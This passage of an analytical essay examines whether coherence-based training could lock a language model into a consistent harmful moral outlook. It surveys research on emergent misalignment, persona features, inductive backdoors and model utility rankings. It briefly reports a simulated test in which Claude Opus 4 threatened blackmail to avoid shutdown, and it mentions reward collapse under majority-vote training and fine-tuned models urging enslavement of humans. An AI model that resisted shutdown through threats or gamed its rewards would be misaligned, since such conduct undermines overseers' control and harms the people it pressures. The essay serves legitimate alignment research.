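| Considered judgments | Examples and preferences that people have selected |
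| Moral principles | The patterns of behaviour the model learns |
| Background theories | Written guidelines, ethical theories and scientific knowledge |
| Mutual adjustment | Repeated testing, criticism and retraining |

In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles. Brophy's main criticism of current practice is that these principles can stay fixed while the model changes to fit them, whereas Rawls's method would leave them open to revision. He also stresses that the designers do the reflecting, because he thinks a model's outputs are not beliefs and the model does not endorse its principles.

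In this comparison, ICM skips the stage where people select the considered judgments. The search works directly on what the model has absorbed from unfiltered text, and people contribute only the list of claims, the wording of the prompt and the rules for what counts as a contradiction. Anyone who shares Brandt's doubts about moral intuitions has more reason to worry about ICM than about ordinary training.

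Brophy accepts that reflective equilibrium may allow several equally coherent results, but replies that we can compare them by explanatory power, simplicity and fit with the evidence. But the outlook of a Caligula with a single aim would do well on all three.

Bad behaviour need not be a sign of incoherence, though the comparison can also make it look like one. Brophy discusses a test in which Claude Opus 4, facing shutdown in a simulation, sometimes threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair. He sees this as a conflict between the model's principle of harmlessness and its judgments under pressure. He may be right, but a model that was coherent and cared only about staying in operation could behave the same way, being helpful in ordinary conversations and making threats when they were useful.

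## Models that took on a broadly harmful outlook after narrow training (2025 and 2026)

To pursue one bad aim coherently, a model would need an outlook that held from one conversation to the next. Methods such as ICM select among answers that a model can already predict, so it matters whether the model already has anything like a unified bad outlook that training could bring out. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 bear on this, although hardly any of them involved training for consistency. In most, researchers fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a small set of examples) to misbehave in one narrow way, then checked how it behaved elsewhere.

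### Insecure code

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment first reported in February 2025. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, asserting that AI should enslave humans, praising Nazi ideology and offering illegal advice. The researchers named this *emergent misalignment*.

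To measure misalignment, the researchers asked eight open questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world, and had another model score each answer for harm. They left out answers that made no sense. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. The rate for the fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a later model, was about 50%.

So the fine-tuned GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers to the eight questions about four times in five. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original researchers picked these atypical questions afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, 6% of answers were unacceptable, whereas Gibbard's Caligula would endorse torture every time.

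Three control groups help to explain the change. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so practice at coding is not the cause. Models trained on the same insecure code did not become broadly misaligned either when the users in the training conversations had asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent behind the examples makes the difference, since hiding a flaw from a trusting user is malicious and supplying one on request is not. The third group, trained to comply with harmful requests, did comply but showed no comparable malice on other questions.

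The insecure-code models, by contrast, mostly kept refusing harmful requests. A single-minded villain would be unlikely to refuse such requests while also suggesting crimes unprompted.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) repeated the comparison with educational code on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and got a different result. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the same code with an educational framing.

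Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model, the kind on which researchers run ICM, so safety training cannot be its only source. After training on insecure code, the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B answered every question with code, so they had to place their questions inside the code of a web app. The base model gave misaligned answers more often than the chat version did. They warn that insecure code and misalignment are hard to tell apart here, since code that displays the message "join my cult" is both insecure and misaligned.

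### Why the broad lesson comes more easily

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues got stronger effects by training models on three sets of bad advice, about medicine, finance and extreme sports. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with as few as 14 billion parameters in the Turner and Soligo work could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent. "Coherent" here means only that each answer makes sense by itself, not that the answers are consistent with each other.

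A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine or about everything. The examples fit both lessons because they all concern medicine. According to the forum post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution, giving bad advice about everything, consistently reached a lower loss on the narrow data, meaning that it predicted the bad answers better. One possible reason is that "give bad advice" is a single change, whereas "give bad advice about medicine and good advice about everything else" also requires the model to distinguish medicine from other topics. If so, training favours the more uniform outlook only because it fits the examples, since nothing in the training rewards agreement between answers.

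Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into a large number of features, many of which respond to a recognisable theme. They called the feature that most strongly controls misalignment the "toxic persona" feature, because it responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in misaligned models made them rarer.

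Their explanation is that a model learns from text to imitate many kinds of character. Some of these characters are more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens the model's tendency to imitate them, including their other behaviour. Reasoning models that Wang and colleagues rewarded for bad answers sometimes mentioned such characters in their written reasoning, including a "bad boy" persona and one called "AntiGPT".

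This looks more like a character being played than a moral view, and partly like a tone. Several of the other influential features respond to sarcasm and satire, and strengthening the toxic persona produced answers in the style of a comic villain. A character can have a coherent moral outlook, as a well-written tyrant in a novel does, but someone can be sarcastic without holding any particular view about moral questions such as torture.

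Nadaf found signs of the character before any harmful training. Nadaf had the untouched model process the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious, and recorded how its activations differed. The differences were similar across four unrelated subjects. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the untouched model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

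This is strong evidence that fine-tuning drew on something already in that model, and a coherence search run afterwards would start from different probabilities. But Nadaf tested only one model. Removing the differences also stopped it from learning the narrow bad habit, so the experiment did not separate that habit from the broad outlook.

### One villain or several

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that a general evil persona explains the results. They fine-tuned six open models, including Qwen3.5-27B from 2026, on insecure code or bad advice, and scored how evil the models' answers were to 822 prompts from a public chatbot site. They also used the original model's activations to measure how far each prompt was from the training examples. Prompts further from the training examples tended to get less evil answers, with an average correlation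 of −0.73. They averaged the scores within groups of up to 20 prompts, which makes a correlation look stronger than it would for single prompts.

A model that had simply become a villain should act like one everywhere. To see what that would look like, Li and colleagues told four of the original models to be evil. The average correlation with distance was close to zero (−0.08), but the models differed widely. The correlation was −0.66 for one, about as strong as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 for another.

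Their other evidence is harder to dismiss. They extracted the direction in which activations differ between misaligned and ordinary answers. In one model, training on bad medical advice and training on bad financial advice gave similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Training on bad medical advice and training on insecure code gave unrelated ones, at −0.04. When they removed the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. If the medical and insecure-code models had acquired the same evil outlook, the rate should have fallen.

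The answers also differ in content. Wang and colleagues found that insecure-code models were more likely to mention a desire for control, while bad-advice models were more likely to give users harmful advice. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also found misalignment that was broad but uneven across questions. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), models that learned an evil character in one domain carried it into others, but more weakly than models that learned a sycophantic character carried theirs.

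### How easily the change comes and goes

Schreiber and Goldstein tried to reproduce the effect of training on insecure code in GPT-4o and 12 open models. They succeeded with GPT-4o, but only two of the open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of their training runs. They asked one of these, DeepSeek-V3.1, to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. The version trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun.

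Misalignment usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven runs that produced it, stopping early avoided it while preserving at least 90% of the model's skill at writing insecure code. Betley and colleagues had doubted, based on a single smaller model, that early stopping would work. Schreiber and Goldstein could not inspect the intermediate stages of GPT-4o's training, but a much lower learning rate reduced its misalignment by 76.5%.

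The change is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues brought a misaligned GPT-4o almost back to normal with 120 examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found a similarly fast recovery, but traced much of it to differences in the length of the training responses. With the lengths evened out, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. An outlook that depends on the length of the training responses is not deeply settled, although it can still do harm while it lasts.

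### A dictator assembled from harmless facts

In late 2025, Jan Betley and other researchers published *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. They fine-tuned a model on answers that were each harmless alone but together matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. When they asked for its name, its parents' names, its birthplace and its doctor's name, the model identified itself as Hitler. It also gave extreme answers on tests of misalignment. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) describe and re-examine this work in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*.

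This model is a better candidate for a unified outlook than the insecure-code models because its answers come from one man's known opinions. The training examples did not recommend cruelty, so the model must have gotten it from what it had already learned about him.

But Graham and colleagues found that their version of the model was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" They conclude that it brings up Hitler and Nazi ideas in almost any context instead of playing him coherently. The original researchers had also made a version that gave such answers only after a particular trigger. When Graham and colleagues trained a model on the same data, it also confused itself with the user whenever the trigger was present.

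Biographical facts about a person can have a similar effect without any fine-tuning. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), researchers put up to 32 such facts in the prompt of Google's Gemma 2 27B, and the model often adopted that person's persona. They then trained the model to answer as it would have without the facts. Training on 200 pairs about Hitler stopped it from adopting any of the 44 personas tested, and pairs about Gandhi worked just as well.

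Here consistency training did remove a monstrous outlook. However, it trained the model to give the same answer in different contexts, and that answer always came from the ordinary assistant. If the dictator's answers had been the target, the same method would presumably have made the model give those consistently.

### Twenty answers to one question

Graham and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuned models hold a single position at all. They wrote 175 short questions on which a coherent agent should not waver, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers, and put each to a model 20 times. Another model sorted the 20 answers into groups, separating any that no single agent could sincerely give together. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, the spread is

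*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

and e<sup>*H*</sup> is the effective number of positions. An even split between two groups counts as 2 positions, and a split of 19 to 1 counts as about 1.2.

Sixteen ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, averaged 1.06 positions. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code averaged about 2.4. When Graham and colleagues asked it 20 times to describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities. When they asked about goals its developers had not intended, it said in one answer that it always strove for maximum power, and in another that it wanted to make the world a better place, even if this meant breaking the rules.

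This is strong evidence against the view that the insecure-code model is a coherent monster. Some of the contradictions may come from general damage to the model, since its accuracy on school mathematics fell by 16 percentage points. The dictator model lost no accuracy, but it also contradicted itself more than the ordinary models did. The questions may also favour ordinary models, because assistants have learned standard answers to many of the ones Graham and colleagues chose.

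A coherent bad model may still be possible. Adding written reasoning to the training examples reduced contradictions in all three models where Graham and colleagues tried it, including the dictator model. Mixing in harmless data restored normal coherence in two models that had learned politically slanted economics, though the researchers ran only a few such trials.

### Coherent preferences over human lives

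Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for coherent values in 23 models that nobody had trained to misbehave. They gave the models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak, and required them to choose one. A model that chose at random would form a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

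They then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number that represents how strongly the model favours it, and allowed for some random noise. The larger the model, the better these numbers predicted choices that had not been used to fit them. To compare lives, they fitted a curve for each country,

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

where *N* is the number of lives. Suppose *a* is 1 for two countries and *b* is higher by 2.3 for the first. One life there then has the same utility as ten in the second, because ln 10 is about 2.3. By this method, GPT-4o traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

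If these are real values, they are a mild example of what Caligula illustrates, since a ranking can be free of cycles whatever it puts first. Larger models also tended to be more strongly opposed to gaining power by force, so the content was not uniformly bad. Rankings grew more alike as models got larger, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is due to overlapping training text.

### Whether the rankings are values

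In a forced choice, a model that has no view about which nationality matters more must still write "A" or "B". Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, question whether such survey answers reveal a stable property of the model or only the design of the survey. Graham and colleagues report that when Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. A forced choice may therefore make a faint association with a country's name look like a view about the worth of its people.

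Mazeika and colleagues allowed for indifference by presenting each pair of options in both orders. Some models always wrote "A", or always "B", when they had no clear preference, and the researchers counted this as a tie. GPT-4o's rankings also stayed similar across seven languages and several wordings. This is good evidence that the rankings are not random, but a weak association could be just as stable.

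It is also unclear whether each model has only one ranking. Suppose a model chooses *x* over *y* 80% of the time and *y* over *z* 70% of the time. If its choices came from a single ranking with the same kind of noise for every outcome, it should choose *x* over *z* at least 80% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports violations of this rule in every model and dataset tested. Mazeika and colleagues let the noise differ between outcomes, so the result may not fully apply to their model. Graham and colleagues describe another test, in which Elena Ajayi and colleagues improved the option that a model had already chosen. Models of every ability often failed to choose it again.

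The evidence is mixed on whether the rankings guide behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues found that in open-ended answers, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. But *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites a study that found only moderate coherence in what models choose in practice.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models try harder for outcomes they rank highly. They first confirmed that seven newer models had coherent rankings, which predicted 94.4% of the remaining choices on average. They then gave the models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, such as saving lives in a particular country, if the work won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than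 chance. They preferred work done after a plain appeal to try hard in 76.8% of its comparisons.

The models did worse work when winning would fund something harmful. That work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated cause. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. An ordinary aversion to harm therefore seems to have affected the models' work, but their peculiar rankings of nationalities and religions had no detectable effect.

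## Which coherent outlook an optimizer settles into (2026)

Hardly any of the training that made models broadly harmful rewarded agreement between answers. Qiu and colleagues offer a theory of where a process that does reward agreement ends up. They treat debate between two copies of a model as an exact instance of a general procedure, coherence optimization. ICM and prompting a model with its own earlier answers are closely related to this procedure.

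### Coherence as a short description

Qiu and colleagues express the joint likelihood of the answers *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on as a logarithm:

Coherence = log₂ P(*a*₁) + log₂ P(*a*₂ | *a*₁) + log₂ P(*a*₃ | *a*₁, *a*₂) + …

A set with a probability of 1/8 has a coherence of −3, and an ideal code based on the prior needs 3 bits to record it. The most coherent set is therefore also the most compressible. Answers that follow a single pattern take little space to record, because the first few make the rest predictable.

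Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with sauces. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% avoid mayonnaise and choose mustard or something else for burgers and ketchup or something else for fries, with 17.5% of people in each of the four combinations. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent set of answers because the mayonnaise eaters all agree, while everyone else is split four ways. Yet mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, and ketchup is more popular on fries, at 35% each.

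To search for coherent sets, Qiu and colleagues use a standard method called Gibbs sampling.

1. Start with any answer to each question.
2. Pick a question at random.
3. Show the model the other questions with their current answers, and draw a new answer from the probabilities it gives.
4. Repeat from step 2.

A setting called the inverse temperature, β, controls how strongly the draw favours likely answers. The procedure raises each probability to the power β and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the long run, it visits each set of answers in proportion to the set's probability raised to the power β, so a high β concentrates its visits on the most coherent sets. Reaching those proportions can take a very long time, however, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a high β can slow the search.

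### What the theory guarantees

Their accuracy guarantee applies to a method that uses coherence together with some correct labels. The method chooses the set of answers with the best balance between accuracy on *N* labelled questions and coherence under the prior. With probability at least 1 − δ, its accuracy on all the questions is at least

1 − √[(2*G* + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / *N*]

where *G* is about 1.44 plus twice the number of bits needed to describe the correct answers under the prior. Suppose there are 1,000 labels and δ is 0.05. If the correct answers take 20 bits to describe, the guaranteed accuracy is about 70%. If they take 500 bits, the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing.

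Another theorem about worst cases implies that the best prior is the one closest to the source of the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model is the closest prior available.

Qiu and colleagues note that the theorem compares priors by a lower bound on accuracy, so a method with the best lower bound can still do worse than others in ordinary cases. They have not tested coherence against other ways of preventing a model from fitting its labels too closely. The guarantee also requires labels. They conjecture that optimizing coherence alone gives the same result under suitable conditions, if the prior has already learned from correct examples, but their argument is heuristic.

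"Correct" here means only "matching the source of the labels". If Caligula wrote the labels and the prior came from a model trained on his court's archives, the same formula could guarantee close agreement with Caligula.

### Better arithmetic and stranger prose

The experiments are small, and none concerns morality. In the main one, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered school math problems from the GSM8K dataset, 100 at a time. In each of 40 rounds, a random quarter of its current answers went into the prompt as examples, and it answered the remaining problems again. Average accuracy over 100 runs rose from 24.86% to 35.58%.

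In a repeat of the experiment, accuracy on 200 problems that never appeared in the prompt rose from about 30% to between 38% and 40%, so the gain extended beyond the problems used in the search. Meta reports 44.4% for the same model with different prompting, so the search may have recovered an ability the model already had, though the two figures are not directly comparable.

In the first attempts, new answers depended only on the current ones, and some runs collapsed. Qiu and colleagues suspect these runs had moved into a narrow region where the answers fitted together well but were mostly wrong. They reduced the problem by *anchoring* the search, drawing each new answer from an equal mixture of the probabilities given the current context and those given the starting context.

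*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a starker collapse under majority-vote training, which rewards a model when its answer matches the most common answer among its own attempts. After 846 steps, a small model answered "0" both to a question about dissolving sugar and to one about the speed of a wheel. Its written reasoning contained the correct answers, but all its attempts ended in "0", so it earned the full reward. This kind of training changes the model itself, whereas Qiu and colleagues' search keeps the original model and its prior throughout.

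Another of their experiments is more relevant to outlooks. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones, including one from someone who had just lost a job, over 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers drifted towards the style that suited the emotional questions, until the model was calling photosynthesis "a sacred invitation". Qiu and colleagues admit that they picked the setup where this was most noticeable, and that two others gave less consistent results.

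Qiu and colleagues also compared base, chat and reasoning versions of Qwen3 as priors. Under each prior, they measured the coherence of eight other models' answers to research questions, then checked whether the more coherent models also had higher ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The trend in this relationship as the priors grew larger was best for base models, worse for reasoning models and worst for chat models. They suggest that training on human preferences weakens the link between coherence and accuracy, though eight models and a popularity rating are thin evidence for this. If they are right, this is a problem for ethics, because developers also teach models to be safe during chat training.

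### A rare outlook that fits together

An invented example, not taken from Qiu and colleagues, shows what these ideas imply for moral outlooks. It has two questions, whether an emperor may torture captives for fun and whether he may torture his subjects for fun. Each has a humane answer (H) and a monstrous answer (M). For each pair of answers, the table gives the prior probability and the scores, in bits, on three measures.

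| Answers | Prior probability | Joint coherence | Mutual predictability | Mutual support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HH** | 0.99898 | −0.001 | −0.00003 | 0.001 |
| **MM** | 0.001 | −9.97 | −0.03 | 9.94 |
| **HM or MH** | 0.00001 each | −16.6 | −23.3 | −6.7 |

On joint coherence, HH beats MM by about 10 bits, because it is about 1,000 times as probable.

ICM uses mutual predictability, which scores each answer by its probability given the other. If one answer is monstrous, the probability that the other is too is 0.001 / 0.00101, or about 0.99, so MM scores only about 0.03 bits below HH. The measure penalises mixed answers heavily but a rare, coherent outlook very little.

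Qiu and colleagues expect the two measures to favour similar answers when there are many questions and each answer has plenty of context. But almost all of the 10-bit penalty comes from the *first* monstrous answer. Joint coherence counts this penalty once, while mutual predictability leaves it out because it scores each answer given the rest of the outlook.

Mutual support is the logarithm of Shogenji's measure, so it compares the joint probability with the product of the separate probabilities. The monstrous pair again scores higher, by almost 10 bits. Qiu and colleagues used this score to detect deception. GPT-5 wrote honest and deliberately deceptive solutions to groups of about five related mathematics problems, and a much smaller model scored them. When the small model judged solutions directly, it gave the deceptive ones higher probabilities, but the honest ones scored higher on mutual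 support.

They conclude that being plausible across many related questions at once is equivalent to being truthful. This doesn't apply to Caligula. A deceptive solution fits badly with other solutions because it has to avoid facts that would expose it. Caligula has no such facts to avoid, because he makes no factual errors and doesn't hide his values.

### Where the search starts

Suppose Gibbs sampling starts at MM. It picks one question and draws a new answer while the other answer is still M. The probability of drawing H is 0.00001 / 0.00101, or 1/101. Setting β to 2 squares the probabilities before rescaling them, which lowers this to 1/10,001. From a mixed set, the next change is about equally likely to lead to MM or HH. Getting from MM to HH takes an average of about 200 steps when β is 1 and about 20,000 when β is 2.

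Over a long enough run, a higher β looks safer, because the search spends about one step in a million at MM when β is 2, compared with about one in 1,000 when β is 1. But a higher β also makes the monstrous outlook much harder to leave.

A search that always takes the more probable answer, as ICM does when it relabels a claim, never leaves MM. If the search starts with random answers to both questions, it ends at MM half the time, even though MM has a prior probability of one in 1,000. It starts at MM in one case out of four, and from a mixed start, the outcome depends on which question it picks first.

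Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied how models lock into answers during majority-vote training. If two answers start almost level, chance differences in the first few groups of samples decide which one gets ahead, and the reward then widens its lead. In one simulation, the answer that started second won 30% of the time. Of the questions they kept training on, 1,792 had a settled answer, and none of those answers later changed.

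Their questions were academic and multiple-choice, and the reward compared attempts at the same question, so the results apply to moral outlooks only by analogy. They suggest that luck matters most when views start out almost equally probable. An outlook that starts 1,000 times less probable than its rival is unlikely to win a vote by luck. But if a model is almost evenly divided between a merciful sentence and a harsh one, a few early samples could permanently determine which it favors.

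### Changing the prior

HH's lead in the example depends on the prior, and further evidence can reverse it. The odds are about 999 to 1 in favour of HH, so evidence that favours MM by more than about 1,000 to 1 puts MM ahead. This evidence doesn't have to include any shocking examples. Ten independent examples are enough if each is twice as likely to come from a monstrous speaker as from a humane one, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

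Real training examples overlap, and language models do not update their probabilities this neatly, so the figure of ten is not a prediction. But the training that made GPT-4o broadly malicious used thousands of examples.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dependence on the prior in reasoning tasks. It found that rewards based on a model's own confidence, or on agreement among its answers, sharpen the preferences the model starts with. This improves performance when the model's confident answers tend to be right and worsens it when they tend to be wrong. Performance rose and then fell with every method tested, and the prior determined how soon it fell. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) likewise concludes that agreement among a model's answers gives no independent guarantee that they are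 correct.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tries to explain when majority-vote rewards can replace verified ones, based on whether the voting errors share a component across a batch of questions. Unrelated errors pull the model in different directions and cancel out, so a model with a few scattered prejudices might improve. A monstrous outlook's errors all point the same way, so they do not cancel.

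### When decent people disagree

Even if nobody tampers with the prior, a monstrous outlook can be the most coherent because it is easier to predict, as in the mayonnaise example. Decent people disagree about many things, such as whether to lie to a dying parent, so their views are much harder to predict than those of a Caligula whose only policy is to maximize suffering.

Suppose we add 11 hard dilemmas to the two questions about torture. The humane outlook leaves each dilemma at even odds, while the monstrous outlook makes one answer 99% likely. The most probable humane set then has a probability of 0.99898 × 0.5¹¹, or about 0.0005, and the most probable monstrous set has a probability of 0.001 × 0.99¹¹, or about 0.0009. The monstrous set is now the most coherent, although the humane sets together still have 99.9% of the probability. If we measure coherence by mutual predictability instead,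 a single dilemma is enough to put the monstrous set ahead.

This problem comes from insisting on the single most coherent set. In the long run, Gibbs sampling with β at 1 would produce a humane set about 999 times in 1,000. Qiu and colleagues recommend keeping β moderate and stopping early, mainly to avoid collapse, and the same advice would help here. ICM's good results on the ETHICS benchmark offer only limited reassurance, because the benchmark leaves out contested items, which are the most like these dilemmas.

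### What does the excluding

When a search ends in a humane outlook, we can test which of its inputs kept the monstrous one out. We swap the humane and monstrous answers throughout an input and see whether the result reverses. The swap doesn't change the formula for coherence, so coherence is a purely formal constraint.

Human text in the prior is a substantive constraint by this test, because the same search would favour MM if HH and MM exchanged probabilities. The constraint comes from the books and websites the model learned from, where a great many people wrote that cruelty is wrong, and not from the algorithm itself. It is a tendency rather than a rule, so enough contrary evidence can outweigh it.

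Trusted labels are also substantive constraints, and more explicit ones. If a person fixes the first answer as H, the odds that the second is also H are about 100,000 to 1. The humane set then leads its only remaining rival by about 23 bits on mutual predictability, whereas without a label it led MM by 0.03 bits. Coherence is very useful here because it carries one good judgment over to related cases, though it would do the same with a bad one. If the label were M, the second answer would have a 0.99 probability of being M.

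The choice of cases is harder to classify. A list of questions does not specify which answers are good, so it counts as formal under the test. But the 11 dilemmas changed which outlook won without changing anyone's view of torture, and whoever compiles a list needs some moral judgment to know which cases matter.

Canavan and colleagues tested how an unbalanced list affects the task of telling malicious computer commands from safe ones, which has clear answers. When at least 99% of the unlabelled examples were safe, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 0.87 with the larger of two models, but only 0.67 with the smaller. A list almost entirely of decent behaviour might likewise be a poor basis for recognising cruelty.

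Knowing which moral questions a model treats as open would let the compiler leave them out or handle them separately. The methods that Canavan and colleagues tested were little help, because they assigned about as much confidence to political opinions as to solutions to mathematics problems.

Anchoring is a formal instruction to stay near the starting point, so its moral effect depends entirely on the moral content there. In the two-question example, if the starting prompt contains no answers, half the weight in each draw comes from the original prior, and the chance of leaving MM in one step rises from about 1% to about 50%. If the starting prompt already contains the monstrous answers, anchoring helps to keep the search at MM.

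### How far human writing can be trusted

The best reason for optimism is that humane outlooks dominate human writing. Most people who write about torturing others for fun condemn it, and a novel with a cruel emperor usually makes his victims' suffering plain. A model that learns from such text strongly favors humane answers from the start. Alizadeh and colleagues found that ICM's labels closely match people's everyday moral judgments, which suggests that models do start out this way.

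The two-question example may also exaggerate how well monstrous answers fit together. Actual tyrants tend to make excuses, appeal to justice and love their families. If a model learns about cruelty mostly from people like them, one monstrous answer may not reliably predict the next, and it would be hard to form a coherent Caligula from their writings.

Qiu and colleagues also argue from history that incoherence with new observations has almost always exposed ideologies that were wrong in hindsight, such as the moral defence of slavery. They give the idea of universal human rights as an example of such an observation. But universal human rights are a moral principle, not an observation, and a slaveholder contradicted himself only if he accepted that principle. Their argument is stronger as a claim about the prior. A model trained on modern text has learned the principle along with much else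 that depends on it, so a defence of slavery would fit badly with the rest of what it has learned.

How reassuring this is depends on how strongly the search optimizes. Qiu and colleagues expect that a small mismatch between the prior and what people want will have only a modest effect on accuracy. But they warn that it could have an arbitrarily large effect on alignment if the model's good behaviour depends on a bias built into the prior.

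The outlook a model settles into also depends on which human writing it learned from. Some researchers now train models only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduces TypewriterLM, whose training text ends in 1913 to keep out modern information and perspectives. Another model, Talkie, learned from 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English published before 1930.

In *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), 240 people talked to either Talkie or a modern model, GPT-5.5, then predicted whether it would call various contested situations good, bad or neither. People tend to believe that past societies were more moral than today's. Those who talked to Talkie moved away from this belief more than those who talked to GPT-5.5, which suggests that Talkie's moral judgments were worse than they had expected.

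The evidence is indirect, and Yakura and colleagues note that Talkie differs from GPT-5.5 in more than its cutoff date. They also caution that such a model cannot establish what people in 1930 believed. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer as writers from the past, raises the related doubt that a model of old texts may not model the minds of the people who wrote them. But a coherence search depends only on the texts. If researchers ran the same search on Talkie and on a modern model, the search could settle into a different moral outlook for each, and comparing the outlooks' coherence scores would not show which was better.
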